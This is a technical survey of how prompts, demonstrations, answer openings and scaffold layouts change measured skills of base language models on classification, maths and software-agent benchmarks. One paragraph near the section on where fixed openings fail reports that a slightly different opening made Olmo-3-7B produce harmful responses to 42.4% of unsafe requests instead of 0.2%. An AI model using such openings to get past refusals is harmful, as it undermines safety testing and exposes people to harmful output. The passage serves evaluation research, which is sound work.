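A stricter test of learning gives the model a rule it can't have seen before. Pan and colleagues replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with numbers, letters or symbols, and drew a new random assignment for each prompt. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT-66B, a base model from Meta, scored as well as they did with ordinary labels. Smaller models improved little with more demonstrations. Pan and colleagues caution that a large model might still translate the symbols back into categories from pretraining. If so, a model that already separates good reviews from bad only has to learn which group is called 0.

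Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, went further and reversed the labels. They gave models 16 demonstrations per class, with positive examples labelled negative and negative examples labelled positive, but marked the answers against the original labels. A model that followed the prompt would therefore score below 50%. Google's base PaLM model fell as low as 31%, while the base GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%. PaLM's instruction-tuned versions didn't drop below chance either, so findings about chat models may not hold for base models. Kossen and colleagues also found that models stopped improving before fully adopting a rule that contradicted pretraining.

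The inputs in both experiments were still ordinary English, which could help a model recognise the task. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced some of the input words. In one version, each of these words always had the same replacement, so "school" might become "apple" everywhere. In the other, the replacement changed at random each time. Both versions replaced the same words, but only the first had a code that a model could work out.

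With 20 demonstrations, four base models did better on the consistent version in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The average advantage was about 3 points. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, classified 72.3% of Amazon reviews correctly with consistent replacements and 64.7% with random ones, and the gap grew to 10 points with 50 demonstrations. Fang and colleagues usually chose demonstrations that contained the replaced words from the test question, so demonstrations chosen at random might help less. This is good evidence that base models learn something from a prompt, but most of their accuracy on these tasks did not depend on that learning.

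Kossen and colleagues provide perhaps the clearest evidence that models can learn new information from examples in the prompt. They showed LLaMa-2 models private messages between two members of their team, labelled by author, and asked who had written a new one. The models did significantly better than guessing, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. They may have learned in pretraining how writing styles differ, but these messages had never been public, so the models must have learned which style belonged to which author from the examples.

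Task recognition and task learning may also depend on partly different attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) found that some heads mainly moved the model's internal state towards the set of possible labels, while others moved it towards the correct label within that set.

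### How much random labels recover in newer models

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, measured how much of the benefit of demonstrations survives without correct labels. They used base versions of Llama 3.1 and turned each task into a series of true-or-false judgements. On GSM8K, for instance, the model did not solve school mathematics problems but judged whether a given solution was right, so guessing would score 50%. The share of the gain that random labels recover is

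$$\frac{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{zero}}}{A_{\text{correct}} - A_{\text{zero}}}$$

where each A is the accuracy with that kind of prompt, and the correct-label prompt contains many demonstrations. Two randomly labelled demonstrations recovered 53–93% of the gain, depending on the dataset. On Alpaca, where the model judged which of two responses people had preferred, a single example with a random label came within a point of a few-shot prompt with correct labels.

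Correct labels mattered more on GSM8K. With random labels, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with four demonstrations, roughly 10 points above zero-shot. With correct labels, it kept rising to about 68% at 16 demonstrations. A fourth dataset, on the gender of blog authors, falls outside the 53–93% range because random labels made the model significantly worse than no demonstrations. Its zero-shot accuracy was already about 75%, and many correct labels raised it only to about 78%. The model evidently had little trouble recognising this task, so false labels could hurt its accuracy more than help it.

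The last few points on GSM8K may not come from task learning, although they look like it. In another experiment from the same study, Shrivastava and colleagues had the model label some examples itself, then used those labels in the demonstrations for the next round. On the blog dataset, one round was enough to match the accuracy reached with correct labels. GSM8K needed at least two rounds before accuracy improved much. No person had supplied an answer, so the improvement had to come from knowledge the model already had. Correct labels can therefore beat random ones even when they add nothing to what the model knows, perhaps because a consistent set of examples makes the task clearer.

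These conditions were favourable because the classes were balanced and no misleading pattern was more obvious than the truth. The researchers say such methods did significantly worse in more realistic tests. The earlier work they were re-examining used different prompts, which ended with a stray space that may have lowered its scores.

### Demonstrations with written-out reasoning

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which each demonstration includes the steps that lead to the answer. A prompt of this kind might contain:

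```
Problem: A box holds 12 eggs. Ana buys 3 boxes and breaks 5 eggs.
How many whole eggs does she have?
Solution: 3 boxes hold 3 × 12 = 36 eggs. 36 − 5 = 31. The answer is 31.
```

After seeing worked examples in the prompt, the model tends to write out steps before answering a new problem. This adds to the computation that goes into the answer. A model that must answer immediately chooses the first token of its answer in a single run of the network. If it first writes an intermediate result, such as "36", later runs can use that number as input.

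The demonstrations don't contain the steps for the new problem, so the model has to produce those itself. Min and colleagues describe an experiment by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh that is similar to their own work on labels. Replacing a demonstration's reasoning with reasoning from a different problem lowered scores significantly, but putting wrong equations into otherwise suitable reasoning did less harm than expected. The model seems to need demonstrations whose steps relate to the problem being solved in them, even if the steps contain mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes a version with no demonstrations, in which an instruction alone often leads the model to write out its reasoning, so in those cases the model can't have learned to reason from demonstrations.

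Demonstrations that include reasoning take up a lot of room in the prompt. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that one geometry demonstration with its reasoning could be about 30 times as long as an example from BANKING77, a set of short customer queries to a bank. Its experiments therefore stop at 128 demonstrations, whereas hundreds or thousands of ordinary ones may fit. The model's answers are also longer, and the evaluator has to let the model generate them instead of comparing the probabilities of a few options. The resulting score is a lower bound on skill only when the model is allowed the extra tokens, and it doesn't show that the model could give the same answers without writing out its reasoning first.

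### Hundreds of demonstrations

Newer models accept much longer prompts than GPT-3 did, and some can fit a whole training set in the prompt. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of Llama-2 7B that other researchers had adapted to read 80,000 tokens. Going from 10 demonstrations to 1,000 raised its accuracy by an average of 36.8 points across five classification datasets and by 50.8 points on one of them.

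The datasets help explain these late gains, which would be hard to attribute to recognition alone. The model has to sort short questions and requests into between 6 and 151 categories, depending on the dataset. Ten demonstrations can show at most ten of the 151 categories, and names such as "top up failed" and "lost or stolen card" reflect choices by whoever built the dataset. The model was probably learning where the boundaries between categories lay, not simply learning to avoid invalid labels, since the tests allowed it to output only valid ones.

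Bertsch and colleagues think that the model mostly finds demonstrations similar to the new question and uses their labels, rather than combining all the demonstrations into a general rule. They tested this by letting each demonstration draw only on others close to it in the prompt, while the new question could still draw on them all. Accuracy barely changed. In another test, they chose demonstrations that shared words with each question. On BANKING77, this beat choosing at random by 51.5 points with one demonstration in the prompt but by only 4.9 with 1,500, since a large random set is likely to include similar demonstrations anyway.

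*Learning how to Forget* (2026) uses several of the same datasets but replaces the category names with numbers. Only the demonstrations show which number stands for which category, so no zero-shot prompt could fairly test a model on this task. A high score would depend on information that the evaluator put in the prompt.

More demonstrations don't always help. Bertsch and colleagues saw accuracy rise or level off on nearly every dataset, but *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76% to 73% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, when the number of demonstrations doubled from 256 to 512. Llama 3.2 3B reached only 23% on TriviaQA with 1,024 demonstrations. One would expect this if the small model had never learned most of the facts, because other trivia questions are unlikely to contain them.

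A model can also fail to use information in the prompt. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) gave a Qwen model labeled rows from tables of data and asked it to classify new rows. On a dataset called sylvine, Qwen's accuracy went from 61% to 60% as the number of labeled rows rose from 8 to 512. A random forest, a conventional learning algorithm, improved from 60% to 91% on the same examples, so the rows therefore contained a pattern that Qwen failed to use. After further pretraining on similar tasks, a modified model improved from 56% to 84%. A model acquires the ability to learn from a prompt during training, and a base model can have this ability for customer queries but not for tables of numbers.

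### When a few-shot score describes the base model

If demonstrations only identify the task, a few-shot score is good evidence of what the model learned in pretraining. The examples would then serve to explain the question, and another clear explanation might have worked as well. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) provides some support for this. The base version of LLaMA-2 13B scored close to chance without demonstrations, but its performance with them correlated significantly with that of an instruction-tuned model. Prompting and tuning may have drawn on the same knowledge, though a correlation across tasks could also occur because some tasks are easier than others.

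If the demonstrations teach the task, the score is still a lower bound on skill as long as the budget includes them, because the model learns from the examples without any change to its weights. But the score no longer shows that the model could perform the task for someone without the examples. In the private-message task, LLaMa-2 could not have learned how two strangers write from any wording of the instructions. Its skill was at chance level without labelled messages and higher with them.

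The budget should therefore include the number of correctly labelled examples as well as the number of tokens or samples. An evaluator can run the same prompt with random labels, and with labels the model produced itself, to see how much of the gain depends on outside information. That share will differ between tasks, and random labels can mislead, as they did with the blog posts. Leaving sampling error aside, Llama 3.1 8B has a lower bound on GSM8K of about 68% for someone with 16 correctly marked solutions, and about 61% for someone who has four solutions and does not know which are right.

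## How templates and opening words bring out a skill

Format priming means choosing the template around a question, or the first words of the answer, so that a base model continues with a useful kind of text. The evaluator might end the prompt with the label "Solution:", add an instruction such as "think step by step", or write the first few words of the answer for the model to continue (prefilling). None of these shows the model a solved example, so format priming can't teach it which label belongs to which input, as demonstrations sometimes do. Any skill it brings out must therefore mostly have been in the weights already.

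A bad template can hide almost all of a model's skill. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0% on MATH-500 when Liu and colleagues put the problems in the template DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports 63% for the same model with a different plain-text prompt. Some of that 63% is probably recall, since the model could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from memory.

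### Finding an opening without an answer key

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues tested how much the first two tokens of an answer matter. They started every answer with the same two tokens and let the base model write the rest.

Their search for a good opening begins with what the model is already inclined to write. A program runs beam search, which extends many partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones, on 100 training problems. It ranks the openings by their average probability and keeps the top 20. For each of these, the model then writes 16 answers to each of 30 training problems, and the program measures how far the final answers agree. If p̂_c(a | x) is the share of the answers to problem x that equal a when the opening is c, the disagreement on that problem is the entropy

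$$H_c(x) = -\sum_a \hat{p}_c(a \mid x)\,\log_2 \hat{p}_c(a \mid x)$$

The entropy is about 0.54 bits if 14 of the 16 answers are the same and the other two share a different value, and 2 bits if the answers split evenly between four values. The program picks the opening with the lowest average entropy. It does not use the correct answers, so it relies on the model usually being right when it keeps reaching the same answer.

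For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the program chose an opening consisting of a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". The prompt ended without a full stop, so the model tended to add one. Average entropy was 0.44 bits with this opening and 1.46 bits without it. To check the choice, the researchers tested 500 openings on MATH-500 itself, and the chosen one was within 1.1 points of the best. For Qwen3-14B, the program chose "Alright" and a comma.

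This procedure avoids the selection problem that affects many prompt searches, because the researchers chose each opening on training problems and used it unchanged on every test. The opening "Okay" also contains no information about any of the questions.

### What two tokens added

The table shows how often a single answer from Olmo-3-7B was correct, averaged over 32 answers to each problem. AMC 23 and AIME 2024 are sets of American competition problems. The last column is for a version that the Allen Institute trained with RL directly from the base model.

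| Test | Base model | Base model with fixed opening | RL-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% |
| AMC 23 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| HumanEval | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% |

With the opening, the base model of Qwen3-14B rose from 72.2% to 86.6% on MATH-500, nearly matching the 86.8% it reached after RL. It scored well above the RL-trained model on GSM8K, but the opening closed only half of the gap between them on AIME 2024, the hardest of the five benchmarks. The base model's score on the programming problems in HumanEval fell from 86.3% to 82.6%, so an opening chosen for mathematics can slightly lower performance on code.

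Both prompts already asked the model to work step by step, so the fixed opening improved on the 42% and 72% reached with that instruction alone. The opening also beat a prompt optimiser that had access to correct answers and a second language model. In one run per model, the optimiser wrote openings such as "Let's analyze the problem carefully" and reached 67.0% with Olmo and 79.3% with Qwen.

Worked examples didn't bring out the models' full skill either. With four of them in the prompt, Olmo-3-7B scored 38.8% on MATH-500 and Qwen3-14B scored 52.3%. Adding the opening after the examples raised the scores to 67.5% and 83.0%, still below what the opening achieved with no examples. The sample solutions in this standard prompt are brief, which may have led the models to write brief solutions too. An evaluator who ran only the four-example test would have had a valid lower bound for Olmo, but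 it would have been 39 points too low.

Longer answers explain only part of the gain. The opening increased Olmo's average answer from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but some other openings produced answers twice that long and scored below the plain prompt. When the researchers cut all answers off at the same length, the "Okay" answers were ahead at cutoffs of 1,000 tokens or more. The first word can also have a lasting effect on length. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) describes experiments that swapped it, for instance from "Okay" to "First", after the model had written 50 to 200 further tokens. The swap still affected how much more the model wrote.

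Very small differences in the opening could change the score a lot. On MATH-500, Olmo scored 76.6% with the full stop and blank line alone, because it nearly always wrote "Okay" next. It scored 74.9% with "Okay" alone. With a full stop and a single line break, it scored 26.2%, well below its score with no fixed opening. This was because it then often wrote "Answer" and a number, or started on another problem. With pairs of random tokens, it scored between 27% and 42%.

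The unprimed score is an average over these openings. In 2,000 answers that Olmo wrote freely, 29% began with a blank line and were right 71.6% of the time, 56% began with a single line break and were right 24.8% of the time, and the other 15% were right 45.6% of the time:

$$0.29 \times 71.6 + 0.56 \times 24.8 + 0.15 \times 45.6 \approx 41.5$$

Most of the failures came from answers that had started badly. The same model solved 94.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts when it wrote its own opening, and 95.4% with a fixed opening, so fixing the opening mainly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

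### What reinforcement learning changes at the first tokens

The probability that a model writes an opening c and then a continuation y splits into two factors:

$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

Prefilling sets the first factor, the probability of the opening, to 1 and doesn't change the second. RL can change both, but Wang and colleagues found that in these models it mostly changed the first. RL raised the probability of Olmo's opening from 0.14 to 0.65 and of Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58. The base and RL-trained models' predictions differed most on the first two tokens of an answer, and after that were similar when both models were given the same preceding text.

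Swapping openings between the base and RL-trained Olmo models confirms this. One model wrote the answer up to two tokens past the first blank line, and the other continued it. The base model scored 77.7% on MATH-500 when it continued the RL-trained model's openings, while the RL-trained model scored only 43.7% when it continued the base model's openings, little better than the base model alone.

On harder problems, the opening accounts for less of the gain from RL. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems, on which RL raised the score from 10.0% to 19.3%. Starting every answer with "Alright" raised the base model's score to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain. They then let the RL-trained model choose the token wherever the two models' top choices differed, about 4% of positions, and the score reached 18.4%. Most of the improvement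 therefore depended on choices later in the answer, and the fixed rules they tried for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce it.

A longer opening can raise a base model's score more, but it may also contain part of the solution. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a base model came close to its RL-trained version when it continued from the first 20 tokens of answers by a model derived from the RL training. Those 20 tokens, roughly a sentence, differed for each problem and could include a first step towards solving it. The score may therefore partly reflect the skill of the model that wrote them, whereas a score with "Okay" reflects only the base model's skill, because that word can't include a step of the solution.

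### How "chicken" became a reasoning cue

"Okay" contains no instruction, so its effect must come from the text that followed it in training. Olmo's developers included reasoning texts written by other models late in pretraining, and 83% of these texts began with "Okay". To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues trained an intermediate checkpoint on 10 billion tokens from the same late stage in two otherwise identical runs, one with the original text and one with every "okay" replaced by "chicken".

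With the original text, the model scored 2.4% on MATH-500 when its answers had to start with "Chicken". In one case it abandoned the problem and invented another about chicken nuggets. With the edited text it scored 37.2%, almost the same as the 38.3% it got with "Okay". Both of these figures are far below 78% because the released Olmo model had ten times as much training at this stage. In other contexts, the edited model still used "chicken" to mean the bird and the food.

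"Okay" still improved accuracy although the edited text no longer contained it, probably because it had already done so before this stage of training. But in a third run, the researchers also put "Okay" in front of the questions in short question-and-answer texts. The resulting model responded to "Okay" by writing a new question, and its score fell to 0.2%.

The same edit works on instructions. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text, the model scored 17% when told to "Think duck duck goose", compared with 6% when trained on the original text. The edited model scored 15% when told to "Think step by step". These are low scores from a lightly trained model, but they suggest that such an instruction can work because of the texts it appeared in, regardless of what it means to a reader. An evaluator therefore can't count on finding a good opening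 by choosing one that makes sense to a person.

The position of the inserted word also mattered. When the researchers inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of Olmo's answer, accuracy was 69–71%. When they inserted it at the start of the third paragraph or a later one, accuracy was 23–30%, below the 38% for answers without the insertion. By then the model was usually already writing another kind of text.

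### Where fixed openings fail

None of the openings that Wang and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 8B worked. The model scored 0.5% on MATH-500 without an opening and at most 2.0% with one, because 94% of its unprimed responses contained no final answer that the grader could find. Four worked examples raised the score to 18.7%, and adding an opening after the examples lowered it again. The search for openings also failed on this model. It found the most agreement among answers when the opening was the marker that ends a text, presumably because the program counts a missing answer as an answer, so 16 missing answers agree perfectly. A safeguard rejects openings whose rate of missing answers is more than 10 percentage points above the unprimed rate, but no opening can exceed a rate of 94% by that much.

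Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained only 2 to 3 points from its best openings and lost 3 from "Okay". It already wrote out solutions without priming. The large gains came in models whose training text linked particular openings to long reasoning, but that seldom produced those openings unprompted. The researchers note that the effect may be unusually strong in Olmo because its training included synthetic reasoning texts.

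Openings also affect whether a base model refuses dangerous requests. Given 200 unsafe requests, Olmo-3-7B produced a harmful response 0.2% of the time when its answer began with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", but 42.4% of the time when "Okay" came on the same line with slightly different punctuation. A tester who tried only the first opening would have greatly underestimated what the model could be made to write.

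### Turning a software task into a log

Agent tasks are harder for a base model because it has to produce a usable command at every step. Most agent scaffolds are built for a chat model that follows a system prompt and a strict command format. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified in an ordinary scaffold. Five solved none of the tasks, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, whose post-trained version solves 80.6%. The sixth, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, solved 20.2%. *APTBench* (2025) had earlier judged that most end-to-end agent tests can't be used during pretraining, so it turned records of agents' work into fixed questions.

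A year later, some of the same researchers had base models do the tasks themselves. The method of Qin and colleagues, called ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation), presents the whole job as a document that the model continues. Each step starts with a heading in Markdown, the plain-text notation that programmers use for documentation, and a few lines of reasoning. The command and its result then appear between XML tags, which mark where each begins and ends:

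```
<bash>
grep -rn "def parse_date" src/
</bash>
<observation>
src/dates.py:41:def parse_date(text):
</observation>
```

The scaffold stops the model after each complete command, runs the command, pastes the real output into the log and lets the model continue, for up to 30 steps. The first three steps come from a post-trained model's attempt at the same task. The researchers took them from recorded runs of three such models and gave every base model the same opening steps.

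The scaffold also intervenes when a model stalls. If the model submits its work before editing any source file, the scaffold rejects the submission and adds a reminder that at least one file needs an edit. If the model keeps repeating a command, the scaffold suggests a different approach. The scaffold gives one hint for each kind of stall and ends the attempt if the same kind happens again.

Qin and colleagues ran six base models eight times on each of the 500 tasks, in two scaffolds called SWE-agent and OpenHands:

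| Base model | SWE-agent, single attempt | SWE-agent, any of eight attempts | OpenHands, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.1% | 23.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 24.2% | 4.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0% | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 46.6% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2% | 56.2% | 39.2% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 59.4% | 37.5% |

All six models solved some tasks, though the score depended on the scaffold as well as the model. Qwen3.5-9B scored 11 points higher with OpenHands, while the two weakest models scored lower with it.

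The layout of the log had an even larger effect. On 100 randomly chosen tasks, the researchers gave two models the same information in four layouts. JSON, which many chat models use for commands, wraps everything in nested brackets and quotation marks.

| Layout | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| Markdown | 21.7% | 30.7% |
| XML | 27.0% | 38.0% |
| Markdown and XML | 33.0% | 42.0% |

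The weights were the same in every row, so an evaluator who used only JSON would have measured about an eighth of what Qwen could do. Qin and colleagues suggest that the combined layout resembles the structured documents and command logs in pretraining text. A commenter in the 2024 online discussion *Run evals on base models too* had similarly argued that because most chess games on the web are in a standard notation called PGN, a prompt in PGN should bring out more of a model's chess skill than a conversation would.

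The 100 tasks were also part of the final test, which could make the chosen layout look better than it is. But with only four layouts to choose from, luck can't explain a 29-point difference, and Qwen scored slightly higher on all 500 tasks than on these 100. The 4 to 6 point advantage over plain XML is less certain.

### Borrowed steps and the lower bound

ASAP doesn't show the model a finished repair, so it is closer to format priming than to few-shot prompting. But the borrowed steps concern the same task the model has to solve. Qin and colleagues checked that the steps didn't contain the repair, and limited them to three because longer openings began to reveal parts of it. Even three steps can list the project's files or open a relevant one, and finding the right file is part of the task.

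The researchers measured how the steps affected scores on the same 100 tasks. With no steps, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 24.0% of the tasks and MiMo-V2.5 solved 28.0%. With one step, they solved 27.7% and 32.0%, and with three steps, they solved 33.0% and 42.0%. Replacing the steps with ones from a different model changed the scores by no more than 3 points.

Borrowed steps could help by showing the log's layout or by pointing towards the fault. Starting the log with three steps from an unrelated task would separate these effects, because those steps would show the layout but nothing about the fault. Gemma 4, one of the weaker models, solved only 7% of the tasks with the original borrowed steps, so those steps don't give the repair away. A stronger model may still make better use of the information in them.

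The scores with three steps are lower bounds on what a base model can do after another model has started the job. For someone who has only the base model, the safer figures are 24% and 28%, minus an allowance for sampling error. The hints are less of a problem because they are the same for every task and depend only on what the model has done, so anyone could build them into a scaffold. The description of the procedure should still include them.

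Yu and colleagues used borrowed steps in a more extreme way. They replayed successful attempts by strong models, found the step at which the code change first passed the tests, and had base models take over just before it. The best base model succeeded on 83.7% of these openings at least once in 32 attempts. This was a reasonable way to rank base models, which was the aim, and with 16 attempts the ranking almost exactly matched that of the post-trained versions. But the score is weak evidence of how many tasks a base model could solve from the beginning, because the strong models had already done most of the work.

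### Base and post-trained agents

Even with ASAP, the base models solve far fewer tasks than their post-trained versions. Qin and colleagues ran the post-trained versions in the original SWE-agent, where Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 49.4% of the tasks and MiMo-V2.5 solved 74.0%.

This comparison probably understates the gap for Qwen. Borrowed steps helped the base model, and the post-trained model may have underperformed, since it formally submitted a solution in only 52% of its attempts. Yu and colleagues list the same post-trained model at 69.2%. The elicitation gap is 15 or 35 points, depending on which figure one uses.

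Both base models could carry out the individual steps of the task, but they lost most of their points by failing to recover from a setback or to finish. Base Qwen made a valid edit in 70% of its logged attempts and ran tests in 86%, compared with 79% and 97% after post-training. But it revised its code after a failed test only 32% of the time, half as often as the post-trained version. Base MiMo's main weakness was that it kept exploring without committing to a change. It finished with no edit in 35% of attempts, compared with 1.6% after post-training.

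### The GPT-4 base model and a prediction from 2024

An earlier test, reported in *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* (2024), suggested that base models were unlikely to do well as agents. METR, a research group that evaluates the abilities of AI models, ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, repairs to broken servers and questions that required web searches. The base model, with a demonstration of an agent at work in its prompt, solved 5% of them (±2 points). The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% in the same simple scaffold. METR's improvements to the scaffold raised this to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

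METR had spent only "a day or two" on the base model's prompt and thought that better results were likely. But Ryan Greenblatt, who led the work on password-locked models, predicted in *Run evals on base models too* that base models would consistently do worse than post-trained ones on tasks that developers care about, such as software engineering, even with substantial prompting. The thread had begun with a worry that post-training might hide dangerous skills. Greenblatt concluded that testing the base model would be a poor way to catch them, and that it would be better to test a version trained to do its best with no safety restrictions.

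Base and post-trained models have so far compared as Greenblatt predicted, and for MiMo the gap is large. But a base model that solves more than a third of SWE-bench Verified is still useful to test. It is hard to say how much of the change since 2024 comes from better prompting, because the newer models are stronger in general and some saw records of agents at work during pretraining. The score of Qin and colleagues' own model rose most at the stage that introduced such records. Yu and colleagues likewise suspect that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B worked in an ordinary scaffold because it was familiar with agent-style text.

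The layout test avoids this difficulty because it compares a model with itself. When its log was in JSON, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved about 4% of its tasks, close to the GPT-4 base model's 5% on METR's quite different set. Both figures are lower bounds, and the GPT-4 base model's may be very loose because it came after only a day or two of prompting.

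## How far scores move with wording, layout and order

One base model solved about eight times as many software tasks with a better prompt layout as it did with a JSON log. Prompts for ordinary test questions involve smaller choices, such as whether to put a colon or a space after "Answer", which demonstrations to use and in what order, and whether to score letters or full answers. A human reader would hardly notice most of these choices, but their measured effects on language models' scores range from a point or two to more than 80 points, depending on the model, the task and the scoring rule.

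### Separators and spaces

A tool from 2023 called FormatSpread measures how much the layout alone can change a score. Its developers, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, describe a prompt format as a series of fields. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A small grammar lists the separators, spacing, capitalisation and option numbering that people commonly use. The tool varies only these, and keeps the descriptors, the demonstrations and their order the same. If m(p_i) is the accuracy with format p_i, the spread is

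$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i) - \min_i m(p_i)$$

Testing hundreds of formats on every question would take a lot of compute, so the tool concentrates on the promising ones. It keeps a probability distribution for each format's accuracy, draws a value from each distribution, and tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions. It updates that format's distribution with the results, then repeats the process. Half the tests go to finding the best format and half to finding the worst.

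With one demonstration, LLaMA-2-70B had a median gap of 17 points between its best and worst scores across 320 possible formats, measured over 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The gap was at least 29 points on a quarter of the tasks and reached 88 on one. Using five demonstrations did not help, as the gap was then at least 31 points on a quarter of the tasks. With about 1,000 questions per task, chance can't explain a median gap of 17 points, although it does widen any gap between best and worst scores.

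On one task, the model had to decide which of four kinds of stereotype a passage involved. Just removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the colons must have made the model favour particular wrong answers.

Sclar and colleagues found few general rules for choosing a good format. When they made two small changes to a format in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what random ordering would produce. An evaluator therefore can't expect to reach the best format by improving a poor one step by step, and does better to sample a wide range of formats.

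It is often unclear why a format fails, but Shrivastava and colleagues explained one case. In 2026 they noticed that the prompts in the code for an earlier study by Wen and colleagues ended with a space. Llama continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but with a space after "is", it wrote "1300KM from Spain". Llama's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually joins a space to the word after it, so " Paris" is a single token. In the training text, a space that is its own token rarely comes before a word but often comes before a number. Ending a prompt with a space therefore makes numbers more likely.

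The tasks in that study called for "True" or "False", but the model's most likely next tokens were mainly numbers. An evaluator who compares only the probabilities of "True" and "False" would miss this. Removing the space slightly improved zero-shot accuracy and had a larger benefit when the prompt included randomly labelled demonstrations.

### The choice and order of demonstrations

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 possible orders of four film-review demonstrations on eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Some orders gave an accuracy above 85% in classifying new reviews as positive or negative, while others did little better than guessing. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy was fairly stable across orders on film reviews but varied widely when it had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. Adding demonstrations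 raised the average score without reliably reducing the variation.

Good example orders did not carry over between models. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-parameter version. The rank correlation of the 24 orders' scores between the largest GPT-3 and a 2.7-billion-parameter version was 0.05, so one model's results barely helped predict the other's.

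Most of the bad orders led the model to give nearly every review the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to choose orders without more labelled data. They had the model write new reviews, discarded the labels it wrote with them, and had it classify the reviews using each order. They kept the orders that spread the reviews most evenly across the labels, which is to say those with the highest entropy. (The search for opening words preferred low entropy because it compared repeated answers to one question, which ought to agree.) For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, the selected orders averaged 81.8% on film reviews, compared with 66.8% for all orders. The method assumes that the labels are about equally common, and could choose badly if they are not.

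Order matters less in newer experiments. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on classification, mathematics and general knowledge, using 8 to 28 demonstrations. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across different orderings of the same demonstrations, and 2.3 points across different sets of demonstrations. Part of each figure is sampling noise, because each test had only 500 questions.

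An evaluator with enough labelled questions can get most of the benefit of a good example order. Li and colleagues compared up to 128 orders on a development set, then tested the most accurate one on separate questions. It reached about 99% of the accuracy of the best order for those test questions in classification, and more than 95% on tasks with written answers. About 250 development questions were enough. But the best order for GSM8K did no better than a random one on another mathematics test, so the evaluator would have to repeat the search for each task.

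### Bias towards particular answers

The order of examples can change the score because a model tends to be biased towards some answers whatever the question. In *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), swapping the order of two film reviews in a prompt lowered the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 88.5% to 51.3%. The model was biased towards labels common in the prompt and, even more, towards labels near its end. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. It was also biased towards words common in its training text. On a task with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

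This bias can hide a skill that the model has. With one prompt, GPT-3 called too many reviews positive when any probability above 50% counted as a positive answer. Its probabilities still separated positive reviews from negative ones well, and raising the cutoff to 68% would have made it right on 94% of the validation reviews.

Finding the best cutoff this way takes labelled reviews. Zhao and colleagues instead estimate the bias by putting a meaningless input such as "N/A" where the new review would go. They then divide the probability of each label y for the real input x by its probability for the meaningless one:

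$$s(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid \text{N/A})}$$

The label with the highest s(y) becomes the answer. In their example, the prompt contains "Subpar acting", labelled negative, followed by "Beautiful film", labelled positive. An unbiased model would give each label 50% for "N/A", but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives "Positive" 55% for a new review:

| | Positive | Negative |
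|---|---|---|
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Probability for the new review | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Score after division | 0.89 | 1.18 |

The answer changes from positive to negative. With two labels, the correction is the same as raising the cutoff for a positive answer from 50% to 61.8%, so a review given a 70% probability of being positive would still count as positive.

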